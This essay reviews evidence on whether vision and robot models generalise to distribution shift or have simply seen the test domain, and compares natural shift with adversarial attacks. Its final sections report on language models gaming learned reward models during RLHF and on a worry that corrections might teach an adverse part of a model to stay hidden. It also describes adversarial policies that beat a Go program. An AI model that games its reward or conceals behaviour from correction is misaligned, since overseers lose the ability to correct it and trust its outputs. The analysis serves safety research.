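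## Whether pretrained models generalise or have seen the test domain

CLIP's largest gains came on sketches and other renditions, which ImageNet's makers excluded but which are common on the web. Broad pretraining may have helped the model generalise to kinds of image it was not trained on, or the gains may only reflect renditions in its training data. In the second case, natural shift is still a problem, but these test sets can no longer reveal it in web-trained models.

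### Duplicates and domain contamination

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. Suppose the test set includes a pencil sketch of a lighthouse. If the training data contain the same sketch, perhaps cropped or slightly shifted, it is a duplicate, and the model may get it right because it has memorised it. If they contain only other pencil sketches, of lighthouses or of anything else, the overlap is domain contamination, where the model has trained on the style but can't have memorised the test image.

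*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* suggests that overlap between training and test data may explain part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Duplicates alone are too rare to explain much of it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch's images. They found one in LAION-400M, the 400-million-image version of LAION, for 3.1 percent of the images, and one in ImageNet's training set for 0.04 percent. Memorising the LAION-400M duplicates could therefore raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most about 3 points, whereas OpenCLIP is almost 40 points above the line.

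### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also examined training images that merely resemble the test images. They measured resemblance by CLIP's cosine similarity between two images, which reflects both content and style. Their web-trained model correctly classified about 35 percent of sketches with no close match in the training data, and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate. But sketches with many lookalikes may also be clearer or more typical, so this difference doesn't show that the lookalikes caused the higher accuracy.

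To find out, the team changed the training data. For each test image $t$, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was closer still. Writing $s$ for resemblance, they deleted a web image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}\,s(t,z)$$

By this measure, the remaining web images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's own training images. The team started with a deduplicated version of LAION-400M containing 200 million images, added ImageNet's training set, and trained a new CLIP model on each pruned version.

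| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

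Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. The resulting model still scored some 30 points higher than a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, which would score about 14 percent on the sketches. The team concluded that close similarity between training and test images cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success.

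If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the pruning deleted very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. The model might have learned what sketches look like from these and what dogs look like from photographs. The team did not try to remove all sketches because they saw no clear way to define a sketch. For instance, it is hard to say whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts.

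### Removing the whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted it anyway (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted images by texture, labelling an image natural if it kept the fine texture of real surfaces, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages, pages of text and borderline cases went into a third, ambiguous group. One researcher labelled 19,000 web images this way, and the team used most of them to train programs that sorted the rest.

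The programs accepted an image only when their confidence passed a threshold. In a check, 98 percent of the images accepted at that threshold were classified correctly. From the 200 million web images, the programs extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and set aside the rest, almost two thirds, as uncertain. The team cleaned the test sets in the same way because they also mixed natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the researchers labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

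They then trained CLIP models of the same design on four collections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned versions of five natural and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
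| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely affected accuracy on photographs. With anything from 4 million to 57 million training images, a model trained on natural images alone was about 40 percent as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random web sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

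The experiment has some weaknesses, but they probably don't overturn the result. The filter must have let some renditions through, which would have inflated the natural-only model's results. The team did not check that both groups of images showed the same objects, so the renditions might have included more of the objects in the tests. But that should have raised accuracy on photographs too, and it fell slightly. The natural-only collection also lacked the ambiguous images, but adding clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

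"Illusion" is still too strong a word for some of the results. The natural-only model classified 17.8 percent of renditions correctly, compared with less than 1 percent for guessing, so it had learned something from photographs that carried over to drawings.

The result also provides little evidence about shifts between ordinary photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so CLIP's smaller gains on those tests don't depend on renditions. They may depend on training images that resemble the test images in other ways, since web photographs probably show more chairs from odd angles than ImageNet does. Nobody has tested this by removing all such photographs, and "odd angle" would be even harder to define than "sketch".

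### How both results can be true

The 2023 pruning removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. When the team ran their sorting programs on the most heavily pruned collection, they found that at least 6.4 percent of it, or about 12 million images, were clear renditions. The unpruned collection had about 16 million.

Twelve million renditions seem to be more than enough. The random sample of 57 million web images contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, and the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the model trained with 13 million of them. A model therefore doesn't need training sketches that closely match the test sketches, as long as it has seen plenty of others. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP generalises well to new images in a familiar style but poorly to a new style. In terms of the Gaussian model, the renditions contain information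 about the direction of the shift.

This doesn't settle whether a model can recognise sketched dogs after seeing only sketches of other things. The pruned data may still have included many sketches of dogs that were less similar to the test images than the nearest ImageNet photograph was. To find out, someone would have to remove all sketches of dogs from the training data and leave the other sketches in.

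In the team's mixing experiments, when the total number of images was fixed, a fairly even mixture of natural images and renditions gave the best overall accuracy. (The paper puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1 in one place and between 1:1 and 3:1 in another, and only 1:1 fits both.) When the team added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images evidently teach a model much of what it needs to recognise renditions, but it uses this well only after seeing some renditions.

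### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to test whether apparent generalisation is an illusion is to build images so strange that even a web collection is unlikely to contain them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this with six artificial distortions. The distortions in ImageNet-C were no longer unfamiliar, and searching LAION for terms such as "blur" easily turned up similar pictures.

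LAION-C sorts ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applies each distortion at five strengths. A standard measure of the distance between image collections puts LAION-C about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40.

The team tested 58 image models, two general-purpose models that accept images (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people. In a darkened laboratory, each person saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each one to click on one of 16 icons. The table compares the best human score on each distortion with the best score among the 18 models for which the paper lists results.

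| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Average person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, slanted strokes | 55.3% | 43.6% | 58.2% |
| Glitch | Shifts strips of the image and its colours sideways | 78.7% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 53.1% | 98.6% |
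| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches from other pictures | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% |

LAION-C was much harder for the models than ImageNet-C, on which their average accuracy stayed close to or above 60 percent. The 16 image models listed averaged 41 percent on LAION-C, with scores from 19 to 67.5 percent. GPT-4o scored 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent. People averaged 47.0 percent. The best human scores on the six distortions averaged 55.2 percent, about 12 points below the best model.

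The low scores by themselves are weak evidence of an illusion, because much of the difficulty was deliberate. Li and colleagues tried a larger set of distortions on current models and dropped those that the models handled easily. They also set the strengths so that either people or a mid-sized model would have to guess at the highest level.

Comparing models with people largely avoids this problem, because selecting distortions that are hard for models should favour the people. Some web-trained models matched or outperformed people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. This is evidence against the strong reading of "illusion", in which these models succeed only on kinds of image they were trained on.

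It is less clear how the models did this. At the highest strength, the stickers and shapes covered more than 90 percent of the object, and the team suspects that models used what remained of the background, such as the water around a boat. The short viewing time may also have hurt people's performance.

The training method may have helped too. Some of the models learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures during training, and the team suggests that this prepared them for covered objects. If so, these two distortions were more familiar to those models than they look. But one of these models, BEiT-v2, scored 43.8 percent under stickers and only 11.8 percent under shapes, so any such preparation was narrow.

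LAION-C also does not show that web data caused the better results, because the models differed in design and size as well as in training data. A mid-sized network pretrained on ImageNet's wider database scored 47.1 percent, while one of similar size pretrained on LAION scored 36.4 percent, but the second also divided images into coarser patches.

People kept up with the models on mosaic, vertical lines and glitch, which all destroy texture. The other three distortions leave parts of the original surface intact. Renditions also lack natural texture, and CLIP models trained only on photographs did badly on them. The two results are compatible if web-trained models are very good at using whatever texture remains but still struggle to recognise unfamiliar images by shape. This is a guess, since nobody has run both tests on the same models.

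LAION-C's distortions are corruptions, and in earlier experiments robustness to corruptions predicted little about how well models handled new photographs. Results on LAION-C are therefore better evidence that web-trained models can handle something new than that they can handle natural shift.

### Familiar problems that still cause errors

Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, suggest that having seen a kind of difficulty does not always make a model robust to it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested models under common corruptions such as noise and blur, which are plentiful on the web. On six general benchmarks, the open model Qwen3-VL's score fell from 74.9 to 63.9 percent, and the score of a version trained to reason at length before answering fell from 79.9 to 66.1 percent.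 Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because blur can make the text in a chart unreadable. There are no human scores on the same images from which to estimate how much.

Irrelevant content is a clearer case because it leaves all the necessary information in place. Sun and colleagues took questions about charts, mathematics, everyday scenes and other subjects, and used an image generator to add true but irrelevant details to each picture. After people checked that the correct answers had not changed, 506 questions remained.

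| Model | Original images | With irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% |

The newer models lost less, though with so few questions this could partly be chance. Web images are full of irrelevant detail, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the larger losses. More reasoning didn't help, and the reasoning versions often treated the added content as evidence. The researchers altered the pictures and allowed additions that could suggest a wrong answer, so this is not a natural shift, though they did not aim the changes at any particular model.

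*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audits 22 vision-language models, mostly on images designed to mislead, such as a cat with the word "dog" written over it. Its only unmodified photographs are those in ImageNet-A, which were selected years earlier because ResNet-50 misclassified them. On these, CLIP models fine-tuned to withstand adversarial attacks averaged 34.2 percent, less than ordinary CLIP, so preparing for an attacker again did not help with unaltered photographs. SigLIP2 models, more recent relatives of CLIP, were the most robust overall.

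### Robots, where broad data are scarce

Robot control is a useful comparison because nobody can download hundreds of millions of varied robot movements. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model trained on web images and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

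These recordings come from a limited number of laboratories, so the same task tends to appear with the same background and camera position. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, blame this repetition for much of the models' fragility. They tested models on simulated tasks, then tested them again after changing only how the scene looked. The figures are success rates.

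| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% | 43.3% |
| Baseline with varied training images | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

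Moving the camera was enough to make two models that almost always succeeded fail almost every time. Their web-trained starting point did not prevent this, so broad pretraining on images did not carry over to movements learned from narrow data. (The comparison covers only models that use a single outside camera, without a second one on the robot's wrist.)

In a simpler experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views for testing. The baseline model never completed the task it was instructed to do. Instead, it often carried out a task it had seen from that view in training, much as an image classifier might label a picture "cow" because the background is pasture.

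DILL, the team's own method, first trains a network on pairs of clips that show the same movement under different visual conditions, so that the network learns to separate what is happening from how it looks. The robot's model then learns to predict the next stage of the task in these terms. The robot completed 58 percent of the tasks when the views were swapped.

DILL trained on changes of viewpoint, scene appearance, camera and image quality much like those in the test, so in a sense the team deliberately introduced domain contamination. But the baseline in the third row trained on the same varied images and averaged only 38.2 percent, 31 points less than DILL, although the two did equally well in the original scene. The method itself must have contributed. The team also tested on a physical robot with moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter, none of which DILL's first stage had included.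 DILL succeeded 82 percent of the time and a baseline 64 percent.

Targeted work against a shift without an adversary clearly helped in these tests. But the results come from the method's own developers, and several robustness methods for images seemed effective until others compared them in a common testbed.

### Covering the world's variety

A developer may not care whether a model generalises or has seen the test domain. If users send in sketches, a model trained on sketches will serve them well, even if its success isn't evidence of generalisation. On this view, collecting sufficiently varied training data is a solution to natural shift. The mixing experiments support this, since a model trained on many photographs needs relatively few renditions to do well on renditions.

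This solution works only for what the data contain. If a kind of scene makes up a share $p$ of all images, a random collection of $n$ images contains no example of it with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

A collection of 200 million images has an 82 percent chance of containing no examples of a scene that occurs once in a billion images. Collecting a thousand examples would take about a trillion images. Any single scene this rare hardly matters, but there may be very many of them, as with the unusual situations that self-driving cars meet. No amount of older data will include something that appears only after the data were collected, such as a new type of scanner.

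When CLIP was trained only on natural images, it was less than half as accurate on drawings as a model that had seen some, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from a new shift. Once examples of the shift exist, the loss may be easy to repair. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 336,000 images with LAION-C's distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 percent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 percent on vertical lines. They could generate those images with a program, but a hospital would have to collect and label scans from its new machine, and the model would make errors in the meantime.

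## Which explanation fits the cases

Training on examples of a new shift may repair most of the damage, but the same remedy has worked less well against adversarial examples. An adversary therefore seems to make a problem harder. But natural shift was hard without one, so it is worth comparing the adversarial explanation with two others:

- **Adversarial explanation.** Fixes fail because an opponent studies each one and then looks for inputs that it doesn't protect.
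- **Coverage explanation.** Models fail because their training data contain too few examples of the conditions they meet in the test.
- **Specification explanation.** Fixes fail because developers cannot specify in advance what the failures will look like, so they cannot generate examples or design a method against them.

| Explanation | Do targeted methods work? | Does broad data help? | Does a fix last? |
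|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Yes if nobody adapts to them, otherwise only at first | Little if somebody adapts, because errors remain to be found | Only if nobody adapts |
| Coverage | Only if they bring in information about the new conditions | Yes, if it includes those conditions | Until the conditions change |
| Specification | Only against failures that developers can specify | Yes, because people can collect images without listing the failures | Yes, but failures of other kinds keep turning up |

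The coverage and specification explanations can both apply to the same case, because missing data would explain why a model makes errors and a lack of foresight would explain why researchers could not design a remedy. The two explanations' predictions differ most clearly when people can describe the failures exactly but the training data contain none of them.

### Five kinds of test

The next table gives rough answers to the same questions for five kinds of test.

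| Test | Do targeted methods work? | Does broad data help? | Does a fix last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset reproductions (ImageNetV2) | Hardly | A little | Too few fixes to tell |
| Sketches and paintings | Partly | A great deal, if it includes renditions | Mostly, though fine-tuning undoes some of it |
| Test filtered against one model (ImageNet-A) | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, since nobody filtered again |
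| Adversarial examples | Partly, but most defences failed | Mainly together with training on attacks | Rarely |

Image corruptions fit all three explanations. Nobody changes the corruptions in response to the methods, a program can produce the failures, and varied augmentation gives a model training images that are similar enough to the corrupted ones.

ImageNetV2 is the clearest evidence against the claim that only adversaries make a problem resist effort, because targeted methods should have worked there and hardly did. The coverage explanation also fits poorly, because the images were collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's and the choice of web source for training made almost no difference. The specification explanation fits better, since even the people who collected the images could not tell what had changed. Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the drop in accuracy to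 harder images, but a developer who knows this still doesn't know how to make a model better at them.

The best evidence for the coverage explanation comes from sketches and paintings, where accuracy rose sharply when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced some training photographs with renditions. No other row of the table has such a direct test of the cause.

On ImageNet-A, newer network designs helped more than either augmentation or ten times as much data. None of the three explanations predicts this, because none includes the model's design. Any full account of why a problem resists effort would have to include the model's design.

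Adversarial examples are hard to reconcile with the specification explanation, because a threat model states exactly which changes an attacker may make. But *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) points out that calculating a model's true accuracy against every permitted change is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. The specification explanation therefore needs a stricter reading, in which developers must be able to produce the finished model's failures, not just describe the permitted changes. They can do this for fog, because the same program makes the training and test images, but for adversarial examples they can produce only the failures that their own search finds.

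Fixes usually fail to last only in the last row, as the adversarial explanation predicts. But fixes last easily on the other tests, because an unchanging test set always gives the same model the same score. Some fixes have also survived adversaries. According to Croce and colleagues, two widely accepted defences, both based on training against attacks, had held up under many thorough evaluations by 2021, though their protection was only partial. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives cryptography as a more hopeful example. People repeatedly broke its early methods, but the latest have withstood decades of concerted attempts to break them.

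### Extra data against attackers

Broad data helped a great deal with some natural shifts, which raises the question of whether it also helps against attackers. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to track progress in defending against attacks. They found it hard to tell from published papers which defences worked, so they ran AutoAttack on every model. They also excluded three kinds of defence that tend to hinder the attacks without making the model much more robust.

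Almost all the models had lower accuracy on the standard test than their original papers had reported. Even these scores may be too high. One model kept 18.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.4 percent once Croce and colleagues gave one of the attacks more attempts.

In their CIFAR-10 chart, 54 models were around 80 to 95 percent accurate on unaltered images, but all fell below 70 percent under attack. Models with extra training data did clearly better on both measures, so more data does help against attackers. But these models had also been trained for robustness, and without that training, networks are easy to attack however accurate they are on unaltered images.

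After 2020, progress on the two problems diverged. Results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack levelled off, while web-trained models made large gains on sketches. CLIP, one of those models, remained easy to attack, and the FAR.AI post shows an example that required no programming.

ImageNet results from around 2022 give an idea of how far worst-case performance lagged behind. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares two defended models with the best ordinary one, which had 91.0 percent accuracy on unaltered images:

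| Defence | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74% | 43% |
| DensePure, very small changes | 84% | at least 77.8% |
| DensePure, changes three times as large | 84% | at least 54.6% |

DensePure's figures under attack are guarantees for every permitted change, while DiffPure's is its score against the attacks people tried. People can't see even the larger changes in the last row. Ordinary models had reached 84 percent on unaltered images four years before DensePure, so its users gave up about four years of progress in accuracy on such images for a partial guarantee.

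### Bigger models

Larger models might also become robust without special effort, since size has improved many other abilities. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reports tests of this idea on language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models performed simple tasks such as telling spam from ordinary email, and an attacker could add a limited amount of text to each message.

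Increasing model size alone gave weak and uneven protection, with a clear trend on some tasks and hardly any on others. On spam, cutting the attacker's success rate from about 90 to 10 percent took a model some 860 times as large. If the trend were smooth, another tenfold increase in size would lower the rate to about 2 percent. Gleave called this "really quite inefficient". An earlier FAR.AI post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), likewise reports little improvement with size among models trained only on ordinary data.

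Attackers gained more predictably from additional computing. If $p$ is the attack's success rate and $C$ the amount of computation spent on it, Gleave's results lie close to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\log C$$

Larger models tended to have a smaller $a$ and a smaller $b$. They started out harder to attack, and each increase in the attacker's resources achieved less.

Training on attacks worked much better than increasing model size alone. The team attacked a model, added the successful attacks to its training data, trained it further, and repeated the process. Each time the team doubled the computation used for this training, an attacker needed about twice as much computation to achieve the same success rate. But the defender used orders of magnitude more computation than the attacker. At a hypothetical ratio of a thousand to one, a developer would need another thousand hours of computing to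 make the attacker use one more hour. The imbalance may be less severe in practice, because a developer does the training once, while attackers may have to repeat their work for each new target.

The protection also held against attacks that ran twice as long as those in training. When the attacker changed a different part of the text, the smaller models lost most of their protection and the larger ones kept more of it. So size helped, mainly by letting models generalise better from the attacks they had trained on. Gleave still concluded that attackers have the advantage at every size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

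These models were small even by 2024 standards, and the tasks were simple, so the exact trends may not hold for current systems. However, Rando and colleagues' assessment a year later was no more hopeful.

This problem can affect even a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won by leading KataGo into positions that the program badly misjudged. Human experts could learn to do the same. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core weakness.

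According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, these positions rarely occur in games between people. Poor coverage in training may therefore explain why the weakness existed, but KataGo would have lost very few games because of it if nobody had looked for it. A member of the team said in the comments that he now expected scale to improve robustness less than he had thought, although he knew that extra pretraining data makes image classifiers less vulnerable.

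### The same remedy with and without an attacker

We can't tell from broad data alone how much of this difference is due to the adversary. The web contains many sketches but hardly any images altered to fool a particular classifier, so the coverage explanation also predicts that web data will help with sketches and do little against attacks.

A better comparison gives the model examples of both kinds of failure. Li and colleagues did this for LAION-C's artificial distortions, and other researchers have done it for attacks on CIFAR-10.

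| Kind of failure | Accuracy without training on examples | Accuracy after training on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Images redrawn as vertical lines, the same for every model | 51% | 94% |
| Small changes, searched for again after training | 0–10% | about 65% |

Training on examples helped greatly in both cases. The network trained on attacks gained more points, but only because it started so low, and it still scored 26 points lower under attack than on unaltered images. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rows differ in their images and numbers of classes, and because training helped less with mosaics, another of Li and colleagues' distortions.

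The remedy is less effective against an attacker because the examples go out of date. Attacks found against the old model may no longer work on the retrained one, but the attacker searches again and finds others. The vertical lines, by contrast, come from the same program in training and in the test, regardless of what the model has learned. Under the coverage explanation, the new attacks can also be described as missing data, but the data are missing only because the attacker looks for inputs that the training did not cover.

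Let $F_1$ be the share of failures that a remedy leaves when an adversary is present, and $F_0$ the share it leaves when there is none. An adversary contributes to resistance if

$$F_1>F_0$$

An adversary is necessary for resistance only if $F_0$ is always close to zero after serious work. On ImageNetV2, $F_0$ stayed well above zero, so an adversary isn't necessary. An adversary can still add to resistance, because $F_1$ can be larger than $F_0$ even when both are large. The evidence points this way, since data and training helped less against adversarial examples than against most shifts without an adversary.

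It is harder to tell how much of the difference is due to adaptation and how much to the vast number of changes an attacker may try. The two depend on each other, since searching helps an attacker only if there are many changes to choose from. If only a few were permitted, a developer could train on all of them, and the attacker would have nothing new to find.

### A learned reward as a target

FAR.AI's 2023 post applies the adversarial explanation to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so that people don't have to rate each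 one.

FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, so it expects reward models to have flaws as well. Some bad answers will then receive high scores, and a language model trained to score well will tend to learn to give them. FAR.AI concludes that many plans for aligning AI will fail unless reward models become much more robust or the plans can tolerate flawed ones.

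The search involves no malice, and FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process. It still counts as an adversary by the criterion used for shifts, because a different reward model would have led it to different answers. This directly challenges Pope's view that usually nothing is looking for flaws in the training method.

There is good evidence that such exploitation happens. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that developers cannot run RLHF for too long because the model soon learns to game the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that popular reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

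In imitation learning, a model learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, and deception does little to improve its results. FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as low to medium for this method, compared with high for learned rewards. But the rating covers only exploitation, and a robot trained on recordings can still fail when someone moves its camera.

The post also gives subjective forecasts of a 20 percent chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that it will be solved afterward, and a 35 percent chance that it never will be. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

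### Being right about the current model

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply under the post. He argued that ordinary RLHF needs a reward model that is mostly right, on average, about the answers the language model currently gives, not one that withstands every possible attack. If the language model starts to exploit a flaw, the bad answers will show up among those that people rate, and developers can use the new ratings to correct the reward model. Less robust reward models would then just require more ratings. Greenblatt accepted that the raters must not be fooled.

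A simplified calculation shows what the two sides have in mind. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training and $\hat r(y)$ the reward model's score, the best the model can do under a common form of this penalty is to give answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

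A large $\beta$ means a strong penalty. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a score of 1 by mistake, and all the others correctly get 0.

| Penalty | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 1.5% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 69% |
| $\beta=0.05$ | over 99.9% |

The reward model is the same in every row. It is right about 99.99 percent of the original model's answers, but when the penalty is weak, it is wrong about nearly everything the trained model produces. FAR.AI worries about this failure, which high average accuracy at the start does not prevent.

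Greenblatt's proposal amounts to stopping at a point like $\beta=0.2$ and asking people to rate some answers. If they rate 200, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the bad answers, compared with 2 percent before training. Because optimisation has made the flaw easier to find, the developers can correct it and then train further until the next flaw appears.

Gleave, who answered for FAR.AI, largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, he thought, the language model would exploit one flaw after another and never become useful, which was probably not very dangerous. But he expected the number of ratings to matter a lot. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 kinds of flaw. If each round of ratings corrects only one kind, developers need 1,000 rounds. If the reward model generalises well enough that each round also corrects half of the remaining kinds, they need about ten.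 Gleave doubted that it would generalise so well, since image classifiers trained on attacks remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Whether people can keep up

Both sides expect reward models to have flaws and expect language models to exploit those flaws if nothing constrains the training. They disagree about whether people can supply enough accurate ratings, quickly enough, to correct each flaw before it does much harm. Greenblatt thinks they can, while FAR.AI warns in its post that a model may exploit the reward model faster than people can respond.

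In the comments under the Go post, Greenblatt called RLHF "already very fault tolerant". He pointed out that it was commercially popular and that, as far as he knew, larger models needed fewer ratings. He saw no particular reason for that trend to reverse, and thought commercial pressure would lead developers to fix such problems early.

Gleave replied that the trend might not hold for harder tasks. RLHF may need few ratings because it mostly brings out abilities a model learned in earlier training. Teaching a model to outperform every person at a task would take much longer, and developers might then rely on the reward model for too long between rounds of ratings. On some tasks, people may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and asking them more often would not help then.

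They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary mistake can do. Greenblatt expected that a model exploiting its reward model would only be less useful. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might train this part to stay hidden instead of removing it. Neither had an experiment to settle the point in 2023.

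Later work suggests that developers can reduce the number of ratings they need. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method that searches for bad responses with high scores and adds them to the reward model's training data. The method pairs each one with an ordinary response and labels the ordinary one as better, so people do not have to rate anything new. Reward models trained this way made RLHF more stable. The automatic labels are probably reliable when the bad response contains random text, but they would be much less reliable for answers whose quality people cannot judge.
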